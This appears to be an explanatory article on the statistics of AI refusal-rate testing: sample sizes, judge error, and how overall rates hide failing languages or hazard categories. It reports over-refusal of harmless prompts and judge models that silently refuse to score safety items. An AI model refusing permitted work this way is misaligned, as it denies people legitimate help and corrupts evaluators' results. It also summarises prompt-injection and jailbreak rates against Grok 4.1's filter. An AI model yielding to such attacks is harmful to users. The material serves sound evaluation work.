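| 95% | 55% | 3% |
| 96% | 89% | 22% |
| 97% | 99% | 67% |
| 98% | over 99.9% | 97% |

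If the bar applies to the observed rate, a system with a true refusal rate of 94 percent passes one time in five. This is **false acceptance**, passing a system whose true rate is below the bar. Applying the bar to the confidence bound instead nearly eliminates false acceptance, but a system with a true rate of 97 percent then fails one time in three. This is **false rejection**, failing a system whose true rate is above the bar.

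Manufacturers have faced the same choice since the 1920s, when engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed acceptance sampling. A buyer who can't inspect every item in a shipment inspects a sample and accepts the shipment if the sample has no more than a fixed number of defects. Engineers call the chance of accepting a bad shipment the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. They plot the chance of acceptance against the true quality to get an operating curve, and each column of the table above gives points on one such curve. A perfect test's curve would jump from 0 to 100 percent at the bar. Changing the permitted number of failures moves the curve sideways, which reduces one risk but increases the other. Reducing both requires a larger sample, which makes the curve steeper.

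The comparison with manufacturing is limited because a buyer can pick items at random from the actual shipment, while test writers usually write safety prompts before the system is in use. The operating curve describes requests like those in the test, which may differ from the ones real users send.

A system that fails the stricter rule may still meet the 95 percent bar. Showing with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is below 95 percent would take at least 34 failures in the category. With 17 to 33 failures, the true rate could plausibly be on either side of 95 percent, but a release rule still has to count the result as a pass or a fail.

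The Chinese standards apply their 95 percent bar to the observed rate on a sample of as few as 300 questions. At that size, a model can fail up to 15 questions and still pass, so a model with a true rate of 94 percent would pass about 28 percent of the time. Requiring the lower confidence bound to reach 95 percent would permit only 8 failures.

Retesting raises the risk of passing a system that falls short of 95 percent. A system with a true rate of 94 percent has a 20 percent chance of passing the looser rule in our 500-prompt category. If its developer can try five times with fresh prompts, the chance of at least one pass rises to 67 percent. Under the stricter rule, the chance over five tries is about 1.5 percent. The risk of a wrong result also grows when testers apply either rule to 12 categories at once.

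### Choosing the number of prompts

Testers can calculate how many prompts they need once they choose a true rate that should almost always pass and the risks of error they will accept. Suppose they want a system with a true rate of 95 percent to pass no more than 5 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 97 percent to pass at least 90 percent of the time. The test then needs about 880 prompts and allows up to 33 failures.

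If a system at 96 percent should also pass 90 percent of the time, the test needs about 3,800 prompts. Halving the gap between the system's rate and the 95 percent bar roughly quadruples that number. A system well above the bar therefore needs a much smaller test than one barely above it.

The example system's full test of 6,000 prompts is large enough for either purpose. The lower-bound rule reduces the permitted failures from 300 to about 270, but a system with a true rate of 96 percent would still pass about 98 percent of the time. Even under the observed-rate rule, a system with a true rate of 94 percent would pass fewer than one time in 1,000.

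### Near-duplicate prompts

All these figures assume independent prompts. Test authors often write one harmful request and then reword or translate it several times. If the system handles one version badly, it will probably handle the others badly too, so five versions provide less information than five unrelated requests.

Miller calls such groups clusters and gives a standard error that allows for them. It adds a term to the ordinary calculation for every pair of questions in the same cluster. The term is positive when both scores are above average or both are below it, so the standard error is larger when the model tends to pass or fail a cluster's questions together.

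He compared the two calculations on real results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so MGSM's 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

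The effect on a refusal bar can be large. Suppose the 500 prompts in a category are really 100 requests with five wordings each. A standard approximation for the loss of information is:

*effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

Here m is the number of wordings per request, and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. If ρ is 0.5, the 500 prompts are equivalent to about 167 independent ones, and the lower-bound rule allows about 11 failures instead of 16. If the five wordings always succeed or fail together, the 500 prompts are equivalent to only 100, and the rule allows at most one failed request, which counts as five failures.

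Translations create the same problem. A test with 500 requests in 12 languages has 6,000 prompts but only 500 independent requests.

### Variation between responses

Because a model's response to the same prompt can vary, Miller splits the uncertainty in a test score into two parts:

*variance of the test score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) ÷ n*

Sending each prompt K times and averaging the results divides the variance from randomness in the answers by K, but doesn't change the variance from the choice of prompts. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

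How much repeating prompts helps a safety test depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. If 5 percent of prompts always get a harmful answer and the rest never do, repeating them adds no information. If every prompt has a 5 percent chance of a harmful answer, each repeat is as informative as a new prompt. Testers don't know in advance which case is closer, so they should average the repeats for each prompt before calculating the standard error. Treating 500 prompts with five answers each as 2,500 independent results would usually make the confidence interval too narrow.

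Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to remove the variation, unless users will also get the lower setting. Temperature controls how random the model's output is. A model that refuses a prompt 95 percent of the time at its normal temperature may refuse it every time at temperature zero, in which case the test would miss a failure that users will encounter.

### Judge error

The judge can also be wrong, and this can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Let t be the true violation rate, c the share of violations the judge catches, and f the share of safe responses it wrongly flags. The measured violation rate, m, is then:

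*m = c × t + f × (1 − t)*

Solving for t gives the correction:

*t = (m − f) ÷ (c − f)*

Suppose the example system gives harmful answers to 7 percent of its 6,000 harmful prompts, or 420. The judge catches 70 percent of them and raises no false alarms, so it flags 294. The measured violation rate is 4.9 percent, and the system passes a bar that allows 300 failures. Dividing 4.9 by 0.7 recovers the true rate of 7 percent.

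False alarms raise the measured rate, as in the earlier AILuminate example, so they can partly offset missed violations. If the judge also flags 1 percent of safe responses, the measured rate rises to about 5.8 percent and the system fails, though the measured rate is still below the true one.

#### Why more prompts don't help

A larger test reduces sampling error, but not the error that comes from the choice of judge model, the phrasing of prompts or the temperature. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary confidence intervals ignore these three sources of error and miss the true value more often as the amount of data grows.

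Suppose the judge catches only 60 percent of violations, so the same system has a measured violation rate of 4.2 percent. In a test of 500 prompts, that is 21 failures, which is too many for the lower-bound rule, so the result is inconclusive. In a test of 6,000 prompts, it is 252 failures, which is within the limit of about 270. The larger test would therefore give strong evidence that the system meets the 95 percent target when it does not.

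The judge's instructions can have a similar effect. Menezes and colleagues cite an experiment on 400 harmful requests in which changing the instructions moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points.

#### Estimating the error from human labels

The correction requires values for c and f, which come from comparing the judge's labels with people's. A judge can have high overall agreement with people and still miss many violations. The judge that misses 30 percent of violations would agree with people on about 98 percent of responses, because nearly all the responses are safe and it labels those correctly. A judge that labelled everything safe would agree on 93 percent. Arawjo similarly finds that, for pass-or-fail scores, higher agreement between judge and people reduces the risk of false findings but doesn't eliminate it.

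The catch rate is hard to estimate because violations are rare. If people label 500 random responses from this system, they will find about 35 violations. A catch rate of 70 percent based on 35 cases has a margin of error of about 15 points. The corrected violation rate could then be from about 5.8 to 8.9 percent, not counting the error from sampling prompts.

Arawjo recommends a method called prediction-powered inference, which corrects the overall rate without estimating c and f separately. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

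1. The judge labels all the responses. In this example, it flags 4.9 percent.
2. People label a random sample of them. They find violations in 7 percent of 500 responses, while the judge flagged 5 percent of the same 500.
3. The testers add the difference, 2 points, to the judge's overall rate. The corrected rate is 6.9 percent.

The margin of error is about 1.4 points either way, compared with 2.2 points for the 500 human labels alone. Although the judge's labels are biased, by Arawjo's formula they make each human label as useful as about 2.7 human labels on their own. The gain depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human ones. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if the squared correlation between the two sets of labels is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

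The sample has to be random. In the Manacá test, a search for typical refusal phrases counted 212 of the 218 responses as refusals and six as failures. Menezes and colleagues read those six and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure. With one violation in 218, the lower bound on the share of responses that don't violate rises to about 97.8 percent, which clears a 95 percent bar. But because they checked only the six apparent failures, they could correct false alarms but couldn't find a harmful answer among the 212 responses counted as refusals.

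Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels. Fifteen labels would be far too few for a refusal bar, because 15 random responses from a system with a 7 percent violation rate would contain about one violation on average.

#### How AILuminate handles it

Ghosh and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty in AILuminate's scores: the choice of prompts, random variation in responses, and judge error. They consider judge error the largest. To show its effect, they use the judge's rates of false alarms and missed violations to calculate lower and upper limits for each system's violation rate. The grades still use the judge's uncorrected count.

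With an absolute 95 percent bar, a system would clearly pass if the upper limit on its violation rate was below 5 percent. If the lower limit was below 5 percent and the upper limit was above it, collecting more human labels would help more than adding prompts.

### When the judge refuses

A language model used as a judge has its own safety training and may refuse to assess the material it is given. Menezes and colleagues found this when they used Claude to score Manacá and other models on MT-Bench-PT, a Portuguese test of conversation quality. Claude refused to score two of the six items in the test's safety category, whatever the tested model had answered.

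The refusals went unnoticed because the programming interface returned them as normal responses, not errors. The scoring software averaged only the items that had scores, so the category shrank from six items to four without warning. The same problem affected all eight sets of MT-Bench-PT results the project had produced. Menezes and colleagues corrected the reports to show the number of scored items and judge refusals.

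Six items would have been too few for a pass mark, but the same fault could change the result of a larger test. Suppose the judge scores 480 of 500 responses, finds 20 violations, and declines to score the remaining 20 responses. If the testers leave out the unscored responses, the refusal rate is 95.8 percent and the system passes. If all the unscored responses were harmful, the rate would be 92 percent and the system would fail. This is a realistic risk because a judge is most likely to decline to score the most dangerous material. People should label the unscored responses, and the testers should count them as failures until then.

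### Official guidance

Government bodies have begun to publish advice on evaluation statistics, though they have not settled these questions for refusal bars. The most direct advice is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's ten members include the UK, the US, the European Union and Japan. It asks evaluators to:

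- report standard errors or intervals with every result;
- use power analysis, the kind of calculation that gave 880 prompts above, to choose the number of test items;
- run each item several times, because responses vary even at temperature zero;
- check the judge against human labels on a representative sample, and consider prediction-powered inference.

The document mainly covers tests of ability. It excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results, so it recommends no sample size, confidence level or limit on false acceptance for a safety bar.

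In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to running automated benchmarks. In a more technical NIST report, Keller and colleagues test a family of statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. When their assumptions hold, these statistical models give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than a simple average does. NIST advises evaluators to choose the method that suits their purpose and disclose its assumptions, since no single formula fits every test.

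## How an overall rate hides a failing subgroup

Even with plenty of prompts and an accurate judge, testers can miss a serious weakness if they look only at the overall refusal rate. A system could refuse 95 percent of all harmful requests yet answer most of those in one language or hazard category. The overall rate limits how badly any subgroup can fail, but only very loosely when the subgroup is small.

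### The largest failure a total can hide

The overall refusal rate is a weighted average. If each of k subgroups has a share w of the prompts and a refusal rate r, then:

*overall refusal rate = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₖ × rₖ*

Let A be the bar. A system that just meets it fails on a share 1 − A of all prompts. In the worst case, every failure falls in one subgroup and the system refuses everything else. That subgroup's violation rate is then:

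*(1 − A) ÷ w*

If the result is 1 or more, the subgroup can fail completely.

In the example system, each hazard category has a twelfth of the prompts, so one category's violation rate could reach 0.05 × 12, or 60 percent, while the overall refusal rate stayed at 95 percent. If all 300 permitted failures were in one category, the system would refuse only 200 of that category's 500 prompts, or 40 percent. It would still meet the overall target but fail the separate 90 percent floor for each category.

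| Subgroup's share of the prompts | Largest hidden violation rate, 95% bar | 99% bar |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 25% | 20% | 4% |
| 8.3% (1 in 12) | 60% | 12% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% |

Real systems rarely refuse every prompt outside the weak category. If the system's violation rate on those other prompts is u, the limit falls to *(1 − A − (1 − w) × u) ÷ w*, so a system with fewer violations elsewhere can have more in its weak category and still pass. If the example system refuses 98 percent of the prompts in 11 categories, it uses 110 of the 300 permitted failures. The remaining 190 could all occur in the twelfth category, where the refusal rate could be as low as 62 percent.

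The same arithmetic applies inside a subgroup. If a category's 500 prompts are spread evenly over ten languages, the system could refuse 90 percent of the prompts and still answer all 50 written in one of the languages.

### Averaging over prompts or over categories

Suppose a test has 900 prompts about fraud and 100 about weapons, and a system refuses 99 percent of the fraud prompts and 60 percent of the weapons prompts. The overall refusal rate is 95.1 percent, which passes a 95 percent bar, but the average of the two category rates is 79.5 percent, which fails it.

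Averaging the refusal rates of different categories can also hide a failure, because each category counts equally however many prompts it contains. Suppose half the prompts in a 12-category test are about fraud, and a system refuses 40 percent of those and all of the others. The average of the category rates is 95 percent, but the system refuses only 70 percent of all prompts. In a test with 20 or more categories, a system could refuse nothing in one category and everything in the rest, and still average at least 95 percent.

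Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OFFTOPICEVAL*, provide an example with published figures. They tested assistants that had one narrow job and were supposed to refuse questions outside it. Some of the questions were plainly off topic, while others were disguised as part of the job. The overall score averages the refusal rates for the two kinds and combines the result with the share of legitimate questions the assistant accepted. In English, two models had similar scores:

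| Model | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised ones refused | Legitimate questions accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.3% | 28.7% | 99.1% | 77.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9% | 76.4% | 73.1% | 80.0 |

Qwen answered most of the disguised questions, and Mistral refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. The off-topic questions were harmless, but a safety score built the same way would also hide a failing subgroup.

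An average across languages can also hide low scores in some of them. *HealMed* (2026) tests medical knowledge in nine languages and gives each equal weight. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B had almost the same overall accuracy, 65.0 and 65.3 percent. But Qwen's accuracy was 26.8 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more digital text, while Gemma's was 9.7 points lower. These figures imply that Qwen scored about 47 percent in those three languages and Gemma about 59 percent.

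### The test mix and the mix in use

Either kind of average predicts the refusal rate in use only if its weights match the mix of harmful requests the service receives. Suppose the example system refuses 40 percent of requests in one category and all requests in the others. If the weak category accounts for a twelfth of the 1,000 daily harmful requests, as it does in the test, the system will give 50 harmful answers a day. If it accounts for half, the system will give 300, and if it accounts for 1 in 100, the system will give 6.

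Test designers usually choose the mix for other reasons. AILuminate's equal-sized categories, for example, let MLCommons grade each one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a benchmark built around cases where the company's existing models did not yet respond ideally, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

The mix of requests can also change because attackers can switch to whichever language or category works. Their chance of success then depends on the refusal rate for that language or category, not on any average. A rare category can also account for most of the potential harm. If a service receives few requests about biological weapons, failing to refuse them will barely lower a traffic-weighted average.

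### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox occurs when one system does better than another in every subgroup but worse overall. Suppose testers send two systems the same 1,000 harmful requests, half of them direct and half disguised. The judge returns no score for 400 of System B's responses to disguised requests, and the testers leave those responses out of the results.

| Requests | System A refused | System B refused |
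|---|---|---|
| Direct | 495 of 500 (99%) | 490 of 500 (98%) |
| Disguised | 450 of 500 (90%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Total | 945 of 1,000 (94.5%) | 575 of 600 (95.8%) |

System B has a lower refusal rate than System A on both kinds of request, yet B passes a 95 percent bar for the overall rate and A fails it. This happens because disguised requests make up half of A's scored responses but only a sixth of B's.

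The reversal can't happen if both systems have the same mix of requests. The difference between their totals is then a weighted average of the subgroup differences, so if A is ahead in every subgroup, it is also ahead overall. Giving each kind of request a weight of one half lowers B's total to 91.5 percent, while A's stays at 94.5 percent.

Unscored responses are one likely reason that the mix of subgroups differs between two results, since judge models sometimes refuse to assess dangerous material. The mix can also differ when two systems support different languages or when a developer adds prompts between versions. Testers can guard against a false comparison by publishing the number of scored responses in each subgroup and giving each subgroup the same weight for both systems.

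### Grok 4.1 and the missing languages

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) discloses a mistake that had left whole languages out of the company's published rates. Its refusal test is an internal set of several thousand harmful requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. A separate model judges whether Grok helped or refused. xAI had used the same test for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. While testing Grok 4.1, it discovered that an error in the settings had limited the earlier results to the English prompts.

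The five other languages therefore did not count toward the earlier rates. An overall rate sets no limit on failures in a subgroup that the test leaves out, so those models could have answered every harmful request in Arabic without changing their published results.

For Grok 4.1, xAI scored all six languages. The version that reasons before responding answered 7 percent of the harmful requests, and the version that responds directly answered 5 percent. xAI warns that these rates are "not directly comparable" with the earlier ones. Any increase could come from the added languages, a change in the model, or both.

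xAI gives no figures for individual languages. If each language had a sixth of the prompts, an overall answer rate of 7 percent could mean 7 percent in every language, or 42 percent in one and none in the others. The correction put all six languages into the total but did not show whether Grok was weaker in any of them.

### Tests that compare languages

Three studies from 2026 tested the same requests in many languages. They all found differences, but they measured different things.

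#### Refusals in 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. High-resource languages each make up more than 1 percent of the archive, and low-resource languages each make up less than 0.1 percent. On average, the three models refused 87.9 percent of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in medium-resource ones and 43.9 percent in low-resource ones.

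| Model | English | Low-resource average | Lowest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 97.9% | 70.3% | 54.9% (Burmese) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.7% | 32.5% | 9.8% (Amharic) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5% | 28.8% | 4.4% (Amharic) |

An overall refusal rate can easily hide a gap like Gemma's between English and Burmese. If 94 percent of a test's prompts were in English and 6 percent in Burmese, Gemma would refuse 95.3 percent overall and pass a 95 percent bar, even though it answered nearly half of the Burmese requests.

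In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5 percent of harmful prompts, almost twice its rate in Swahili. But it also refused 39.8 percent of harmless prompts in Yoruba, so it barely distinguished between the two.

These models are small and newer ones have replaced them, so the results don't establish that the largest current models have gaps of the same size.

#### IndicSafe

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages. They wrote 500 English prompts, 125 of them harmless, on topics such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated the prompts. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Hindi and Marathi had more safe responses, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous responses.

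All 12 versions of a prompt received the same label from the same model only 12.8 percent of the time. This figure makes the labels seem less consistent than they are, because one odd label out of 12 counts as disagreement. If each version independently had an 84 percent chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12 percent of the time.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the labels. The instructions for human annotators, which mirrored GPT-4o's, allowed a clear refusal to be labeled either "safe" or "refusal", so a model could refuse in all 12 languages and still appear inconsistent. The 12.8 percent figure is good evidence of unstable labels, but it does not measure how often changing the language produces a harmful answer.

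Over-refusal also varied by language. Mistral-7B refused 61.6 percent of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, so a model could also meet a ceiling on its overall over-refusal rate while exceeding that ceiling in one language.

#### AfriGuard

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers ten African languages and English. Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in particular countries, each with two safe and two unsafe prompts. Local annotators checked the scenarios, labelled the prompts and corrected the machine translations. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored responses from 0 to 100 on how well they handled the risk and on their language quality.

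| Model | Safety score, African languages | Safety score, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 |

The gap is small for the strongest current model in the table and very large for the old, small one. But the African-language scores are averages. If the ten languages had equal weight, Luna could score 67 in one and 100 in the rest and still average 96.7. Luna and the judge also come from the same developer, so the judge could favour Luna's style of response.

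Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with unsafe requests only because their responses were garbled or incomplete. They call this "incidental non-assistance". A test that counts any response without harmful content as a refusal, as the example system's test does, would count these failures as refusals. If the developer then improved the model's Wolof, the refusal rate could fall because the model could now give usable harmful answers.

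### Hazard categories

Claude Mythos Preview's high overall score hides a large failure in one hazard category. Anthropic released the model's *System Card* (2026) in April. *Section 8*, which outlines the card's safety results, reports that Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84 percent of harmful requests, compared with 99.27 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the difference came from a new category, illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed on more than 25 percent of requests and Opus 4.6 on fewer than 5 percent.

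If that category accounts for the whole drop of about 1.4 points, it made up only about 7 percent of the test. Mythos Preview would comfortably pass an overall bar of 95 percent but fail a 90 percent category floor by at least 15 points. The category was new, so an earlier version of the test would have missed the weakness. Results differed little across the seven languages tested, so a breakdown by language alone would not have revealed it either.

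A general decline also needs to be broken down by category. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. A slightly worse result in every category or a much worse result in one could produce the same overall change, but each would need a different fix.

Category rates also depend on how people sort the prompts. A request for help forging a prescription could count as fraud or as a drug offence. Azime and colleagues told annotators to choose the most apparent category when a prompt fitted several. The researchers also asked models to sort the prompts into ten categories, and the best model scored only about 59 on a 100-point accuracy measure. If a developer used a model to sort its test prompts, failures from one category could be spread across several others.

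### Agent tasks and attacks

A system may behave differently when it can take actions, such as sending messages or running code, than when it only answers questions. xAI tested Grok 4.1 on AgentHarm, a set of openly malicious agent tasks that include fraud and cybercrime. The reasoning version carried out 14 percent of them, twice its answer rate in chat. The direct version carried out 4 percent, slightly less than its 5 percent in chat. A chat result would have been a poor guide to how the reasoning version behaved as an agent, though the gap could also come from the different requests used in the two tests.

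OpenAI also reports agent results separately. It scores an agent's actions as well as its final response, since an agent may do harm before it writes its last message. OpenAI runs another set of tests for users under 18, who are covered by stricter rules. A combined score for adults and teenagers could hide a failure to apply those rules.

Attacks can produce still larger gaps. Grok 4.1 has an input filter that blocks requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. The filter missed 3 percent of direct biology requests, but 20 percent of biology requests that included a prompt injection (text meant to override the system's instructions). For chemistry, the rates were 0 and 12 percent. If 10 percent of the biology requests in a test included an injection, the filter would miss 4.7 percent overall and meet a 95 percent bar, despite missing a fifth of the attacks.

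xAI's figures for the model itself seem to point the other way. Grok 4.1's answer rate was 7 percent on ordinary requests but only 2 percent under jailbreaks for the reasoning version, and 5 percent and 0 percent for the direct one. xAI says the jailbreak test measured whether attacks made the model answer requests it "previously would have refused". If xAI left out the requests that Grok had already answered, the two rates come from different sets of requests and don't show that jailbreaks made the model safer.

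### When a gap between subgroups is real

Subgroup scores will differ somewhat by chance. Suppose the example system has a true refusal rate of 95 percent in all 12 categories. With 500 prompts in each, the worst category will typically score about 93 percent and the best about 96.5 percent. With 50 prompts in each, the worst will typically score slightly below 90 percent. Testers who pick out the lowest result need to allow for having chosen it from 12.

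Gemma's 43-point gap between English and Burmese is far too large for chance to explain, since with 572 prompts in each language the margin of error is about 4 points. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's drop on hateful image requests as not statistically significant. That drop could be due to chance, but the result does not show that performance held steady.

Translation can create or conceal a gap. *HealMed* compared machine translations of its medical questions with versions that bilingual experts had corrected. The corrections raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others, with an average change of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. These results concern medical accuracy rather than refusal, but they are a reason for caution about gaps of a few points, such as Luna's 2.1 points on AfriGuard.

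Aziz and colleagues translated their prompts with Google Translate. They then translated them back into English and found that the meaning had mostly survived, but this doesn't show that the prompts sounded natural. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had reviewers check 720 of their 6,000 translations, and the reviewers replaced 28. At the same rate, about 200 of the unchecked prompts would have needed replacing.

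Translation may also explain why a model does better in another language than in English. In Lei and colleagues' test, Qwen-3 235B refused 28.7 percent of disguised questions in English but 61.6 percent in Hindi, while accepting nearly all legitimate questions. Lei and colleagues wrote the disguises in English and then translated them, so some may have become less convincing.

The judge may also be less accurate in some languages. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 10 percent of requests in both English and Burmese, and the judge catches 90 percent of those answers in English but only 60 percent in Burmese. The measured violation rates will be 9 and 6 percent, and the system will appear safer in Burmese. Testers therefore need to compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts in each language, since high overall agreement can hide low agreement in one language, just as a high overall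 refusal rate can hide a low rate in one.

Aziz and colleagues had human annotators check 600 of the judge's labels in low-resource languages. The annotators disagreed with 45, and in 32 of those the judge had counted a refusal where they saw none. The judge therefore probably overstated refusals in these languages, which would make the true rates even lower than reported. However, the check did not cover English, and the annotators relied partly on machine translations of the responses.

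The models' internal activity also suggests that the gap is real. Aziz and colleagues recorded this activity as each model read prompts in high-resource languages, and found a pattern that distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. The same pattern usually separated them well in low-resource languages, even where the model rarely refused. If poor translation had simply destroyed the prompts' meaning, the pattern should not have worked in those languages.

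They then adjusted a detector based on this pattern, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language, and used it to identify harmful prompts and push the model towards refusing them. Refusals of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.9 to 12.7 percent. This closed about half of the gap with high-resource languages, but the refusal rate for harmful prompts was still well below a 95 percent bar.

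## Setting overall and subgroup targets together

An overall bar limits how often a system fails in total, and a floor limits how many of those failures can fall in one subgroup. The example system must meet both, refusing at least 95 percent of all harmful prompts and at least 90 percent in each of its 12 hazard categories. Whether the floor adds anything to the overall bar depends on how far apart they are.

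### How the two bars interact

If the minimum refusal rate for each category is as high as the overall target, the overall target is redundant. For example, if every category's refusal rate is at least 95 percent, their average must also be at least 95 percent.

A very low floor can be redundant too. With 12 equal categories, an overall bar of 95 percent already keeps every category at 40 percent or above, so a floor of 40 percent would change nothing. But a model could fail every prompt in a subgroup that makes up 5 percent or less of the total and still meet the overall bar, so any floor for that subgroup adds protection.

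Between those extremes, both bars can matter. The example system's floor permits 50 failures in each category, or 600 in all, but the overall bar permits only 300. Suppose the system sits exactly at the floor in some categories and refuses 99 percent of the prompts in the others:

| Categories at 90% | Total failures | Overall refusal rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 98.25% | Pass |
| 3 | 195 | 96.75% | Pass |
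| 5 | 285 | 95.25% | Pass |
| 6 | 330 | 94.5% | Fail |
| 12 | 600 | 90% | Fail |

At most five categories can sit at the floor. In general, if F is the floor, A the overall bar, h the refusal rate in the stronger categories and k the number of equal categories, the limit is:

*k × (h − A) ÷ (h − F), rounded down*

If the system refuses only 97 percent in its stronger categories, the limit falls from five to three.

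A setting chosen to meet the overall bar may not meet the floors. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes a system of several language models that either acts on an answer or holds back. The researchers chose one cut-off from pooled data and then checked it on each subgroup. It worked well in most, but on law questions and three other tasks, only 71 to 81 percent of the answers the system acted on were correct. The paper suggests a separate cut-off for each subgroup as one remedy.

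### The price of requiring every category to pass

Suppose the testers raise the floor to 95 percent and want to show with 95 percent confidence that the system meets it in each category. The smallest test that can do this has 59 prompts per category and allows no failures. A system with a true refusal rate of 99 percent in every category would average about seven failures over the 708 prompts in all 12 categories. It would pass any one category about 55 percent of the time, but all 12 less than once in a thousand tries.

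Larger tests help. The table gives the chance that a system passes all 12 categories when its true rate is the same in each. The last two columns are for tests with 500 prompts per category, which allow as many failures as the lower confidence bound permits.

| True refusal rate | 95% floor, 59 prompts, no failures | 95% floor, 500 prompts, 16 failures | 90% floor, 500 prompts, 38 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
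| 99% | 0.08% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | under 0.01% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 97% | under 0.01% | 0.8% | over 99.9% |
| 96% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 95% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 95% |

A system that is at 97 percent in all 12 categories is above a 95 percent floor in each, but with 500 prompts per category it would pass all 12 less than one time in a hundred. It would almost always pass a 90 percent floor on the same prompts, which is one reason to set floors below the overall bar. If the floor stayed at 95 percent, the test would need about 1,530 prompts per category, or more than 18,000 in all, to give that system a 90 percent chance of passing.

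Drug trials have the same problem when a medicine must work on several outcomes. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US medicines regulator, describes a trial with an 80 percent chance of showing an effect on each of two outcomes. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of showing both effects is 64 percent. The guidance advises careful thought before requiring effects on more than two outcomes. With 12 independent categories, an 80 percent chance of passing each would give a 7 percent chance of passing them all.

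These calculations assume that chance affects each category independently. If the subgroups are languages and the test uses translations of the same requests, chance tends to raise or lower the scores in all languages together. The probability of passing in every language is then higher than the table shows.

### The intersection–union test

Statisticians call this kind of rule an intersection–union test. The testers accept the system only if it passes in every category (an intersection of passes), because falling short in any category (a union of possible faults) makes it unacceptable.

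Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, analysed the rule for manufactured goods. His example was upholstery fabric, which must meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. He showed that if the test of each property has at most a 5 percent risk of false acceptance, so does the whole procedure.

The individual tests don't need to be stricter when a system must pass in all 12 categories. A bad system gets through only if its deficient category passes its own test, which happens at most 5 percent of the time, and requiring the other 11 categories to pass as well can only lower that risk. Testers who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter, but that matters when a single pass is enough. In that case, if a system sat exactly at the bar in all 12 categories and each test had a 5 percent risk of error,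 the chance of at least one false pass would be about 46 percent.

Berger also found that the risk is highest when one property just misses its standard and all the others are very good. This failure is the hardest to see in an overall rate, and the rule keeps the chance of overlooking it at 5 percent.

Since good systems often fail, a developer might ask for looser tests, but these would more often accept a system that is no better than the bar in one category. The developer could argue that a system with all 12 categories exactly at the bar would almost never pass every test. Testers could let a category at the bar pass 78 percent of the time and still wrongly accept such a system only 5 percent of the time. But a system with one category at the bar and 11 excellent ones would then pass about 78 percent of the time. For drug trials, the FDA rejects even a small relaxation, from 5 percent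 to 6 or 7, because each outcome is critical to showing that the drug works.

Another advantage is that the tests can be of different types. The example system has 12 category floors, an overall bar, an over-refusal ceiling and a capability bar. Testers can check all 15 conditions separately, each with a 5 percent risk of error, without modeling how the results are related.

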